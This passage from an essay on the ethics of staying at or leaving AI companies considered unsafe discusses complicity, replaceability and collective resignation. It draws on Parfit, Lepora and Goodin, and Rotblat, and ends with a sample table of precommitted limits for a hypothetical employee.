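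Kutz's argument fits bombing better than AI, because the crews meant to destroy the city and no model researcher means to cause a catastrophe. But researchers do intentionally work together to build a more powerful model under conditions that many of them consider unsafe. On Kutz's view, each of them shares responsibility for taking that risk, even if she could easily be replaced. This doesn't mean that she must resign, but she might owe the public a warning or help in repairing any harm, and the fact that others want her job wouldn't excuse her from either.

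Derek Parfit reached a similar conclusion by considering the effects of actions rather than people's intentions. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), he imagined a thousand torturers who each press a button that slightly increases the pain of a thousand victims. No victim can feel the effect of a single press, but together the presses cause agony. Parfit argued that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people, even if it harms nobody by itself.

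The same reasoning shows what the replaceability formula can leave out. Suppose a company needs 400 specialists to build its next model, and only 450 people have the skills and are willing to do it. If up to 50 of them permanently refuse, the company can still fill every post. But if 100 refuse, 50 posts stay empty and the model is late. Each of the first 50 refusals would change nothing on its own, but without them the later 50 would have had no effect either.

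Bengio addressed his letter to researchers as a group, so his argument depends more on the effect of many departures than of one. A researcher who agrees with him still has to guess how many others will leave. If only ten do, they would lose their influence without delaying anything. Researchers could avoid this by promising in confidence to resign only if, say, 99 colleagues make the same promise, just as the organisers of an open letter can wait for enough signatures before publishing it.

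Dennis Thompson's problem of many hands makes it tempting to say that everyone at a company is guilty or that nobody is. Chiara Lepora and Robert Goodin offer something more precise. In *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013), they treat complicity as a matter of degree, which depends on:

- how bad the main wrong is
- how voluntarily and knowingly the person contributed
- how much the contribution mattered, or could have mattered
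- how far she shared the purpose of the people who did the wrong

On this account, two people at the same company can be complicit to very different degrees. An engineer who knows that a safety test was cut short, trains the model anyway and wants to win the race is deeply complicit if the release is wrong. An evaluator who reports every fault honestly, and whose results the company misuses, is less complicit. She contributed to the release, but she didn't share its purpose and may not have known how the company would use her work. If she finds out and carries on in the same way, she becomes more complicit.

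### Clean hands at other people's expense

Lepora and Goodin also argue that complicity can be justified. One of their cases is the refugee camps in eastern Zaire after the Rwandan genocide of 1994. People who had organised the killings controlled the camps and took a share of the aid, so doctors who treated the refugees also helped the killers. The French section of Médecins Sans Frontières withdrew, while other aid workers stayed. Those who left no longer helped the killers, but the refugees they would have treated still needed doctors.

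A safety researcher can face a smaller version of this choice. If she is the only person on her team who knows how to find a particular fault, resigning a week before a release may keep her conscience clean, but it puts users at risk without their consent. If she cares about the harm itself, and not only about her own part in it, she has to take that risk seriously. She might stay until she has trained a successor, or at least leave detailed notes.

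"My successor would be worse" is a dangerous argument for staying because almost any employee can make it. If it were always enough, nobody could ever justify leaving. It is more convincing when the researcher can say who would be worse off if she left and how she knows. Knowing that her replacement won't realize a test misses half the failures is a reason to stay for a few more weeks, whereas a general belief that the company needs responsible people could justify staying for a whole career.

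Leaving can also do good that nobody would have predicted. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the American atomic bomb project in late 1944, after he learned that Germany had given up its own attempt. He agreed not to tell his colleagues why, so his departure did nothing to make them reconsider, and the project continued. By the formula, he had achieved very little. But he spent the following decades working against nuclear weapons and helped found the Pugwash Conferences, which brought together scientists from both sides of the Cold War. He shared the 1995 Nobel Peace Prize with them. His case shows that an estimate covering a single year can miss most of a departure's effects, though one famous success can't show that most people who leave achieve more than they would have by staying.

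### Safety staff, model researchers and junior employees

In a review of jobs at leading AI companies, the careers advice group 80,000 Hours concludes that many roles could reduce the risk of a catastrophe, but that others could do substantial harm and are probably best avoided.

Ethics and safety staff have the best case for staying, because their work is useful in itself and they often hear of a danger first. But they also give the company most of its legitimacy on safety, so their case depends on whether managers act on their findings and let them talk about them. Korbak and colleagues describe the freedom to work with outside experts without fear as "an essential safety mechanism". If a company takes that freedom away, its safety staff lose much of their influence, but their presence still reassures the public. Under Davis's theory, they also have the strongest duty to speak up, because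 their work may be the direct basis for a false reassurance.

Model researchers do more to speed up the AI race, so a worried one needs more influence to justify staying. Some have that influence. Google postponed a security feature because nine engineers who were hard to replace refused to build it. A senior researcher with that power may do more good by refusing a particular task than by resigning, if she is willing to refuse. One who worries privately but never objects has the weakest case for staying, because she speeds up the race and gets only her pay and the hope of being useful later. A worried researcher could also ask to move to safety work, though she should tell her manager why.

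Junior employees add little to a company's speed or legitimacy and have hardly any influence, so their staying probably has almost no effect, good or bad. The main benefit of staying is what they learn. 80,000 Hours counts such jobs among the best ways to gain skills and connections for a career in AI. This is a good reason to stay for a while, but it only holds if the employee still has her concerns when she is senior enough to act on them, and several years among unworried colleagues may well weaken those concerns. Staying to learn also doesn't excuse her from telling her manager or the safety staff when a test is missing.

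### Limits for someone who stays

Limits written down in advance can do more than reveal drift. They can also tell an employee who stays what to do, so that she doesn't have to choose between silence and resignation in the middle of a crisis. Ruth's list might look like this:

| If this happens | Ruth will |
| --- | --- |
| The company cuts short another weapons test | Write to the board that day and ask for the reasons in writing |
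| It publicly claims to have finished a test that it stopped | Consult a lawyer and report the false statement to the attorney general |
| Managers forbid her team to report findings to the board | Resign and say publicly why, without revealing secrets |
| After a year, nobody on her team can name a decision that their findings changed | Apply for jobs at outside evaluators |

The last limit tests the influence term in the formula. It is the easiest to neglect because nothing dramatic happens on the day Ruth crosses it. She should therefore set a date in her calendar to check whether she has, and choose that date without regard to when her shares vest.

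Carlsmith set himself limits of this kind. If working at Anthropic stopped him from doing roughly the public writing he wanted to do, he would treat that as a strong reason to leave. He is vaguer about limits for the company. He thinks there may come a time when Anthropic should drop out of the race on its own, and wishes he were more confident that it would. A reader asked what conditions would make that a good idea, but the essay doesn't name any. It may be impossible to specify them all in advance, but even one concrete example would help him and his readers recognise the moment.

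Ruth also has to be able to afford to act on her list. Carlsmith planned to arrange his finances so that he would be comfortable leaving Anthropic and comfortable if its shares lost their value. Ruth could do the same by living on less than her salary and leaving her unvested shares out of all her financial plans, including the mortgage.
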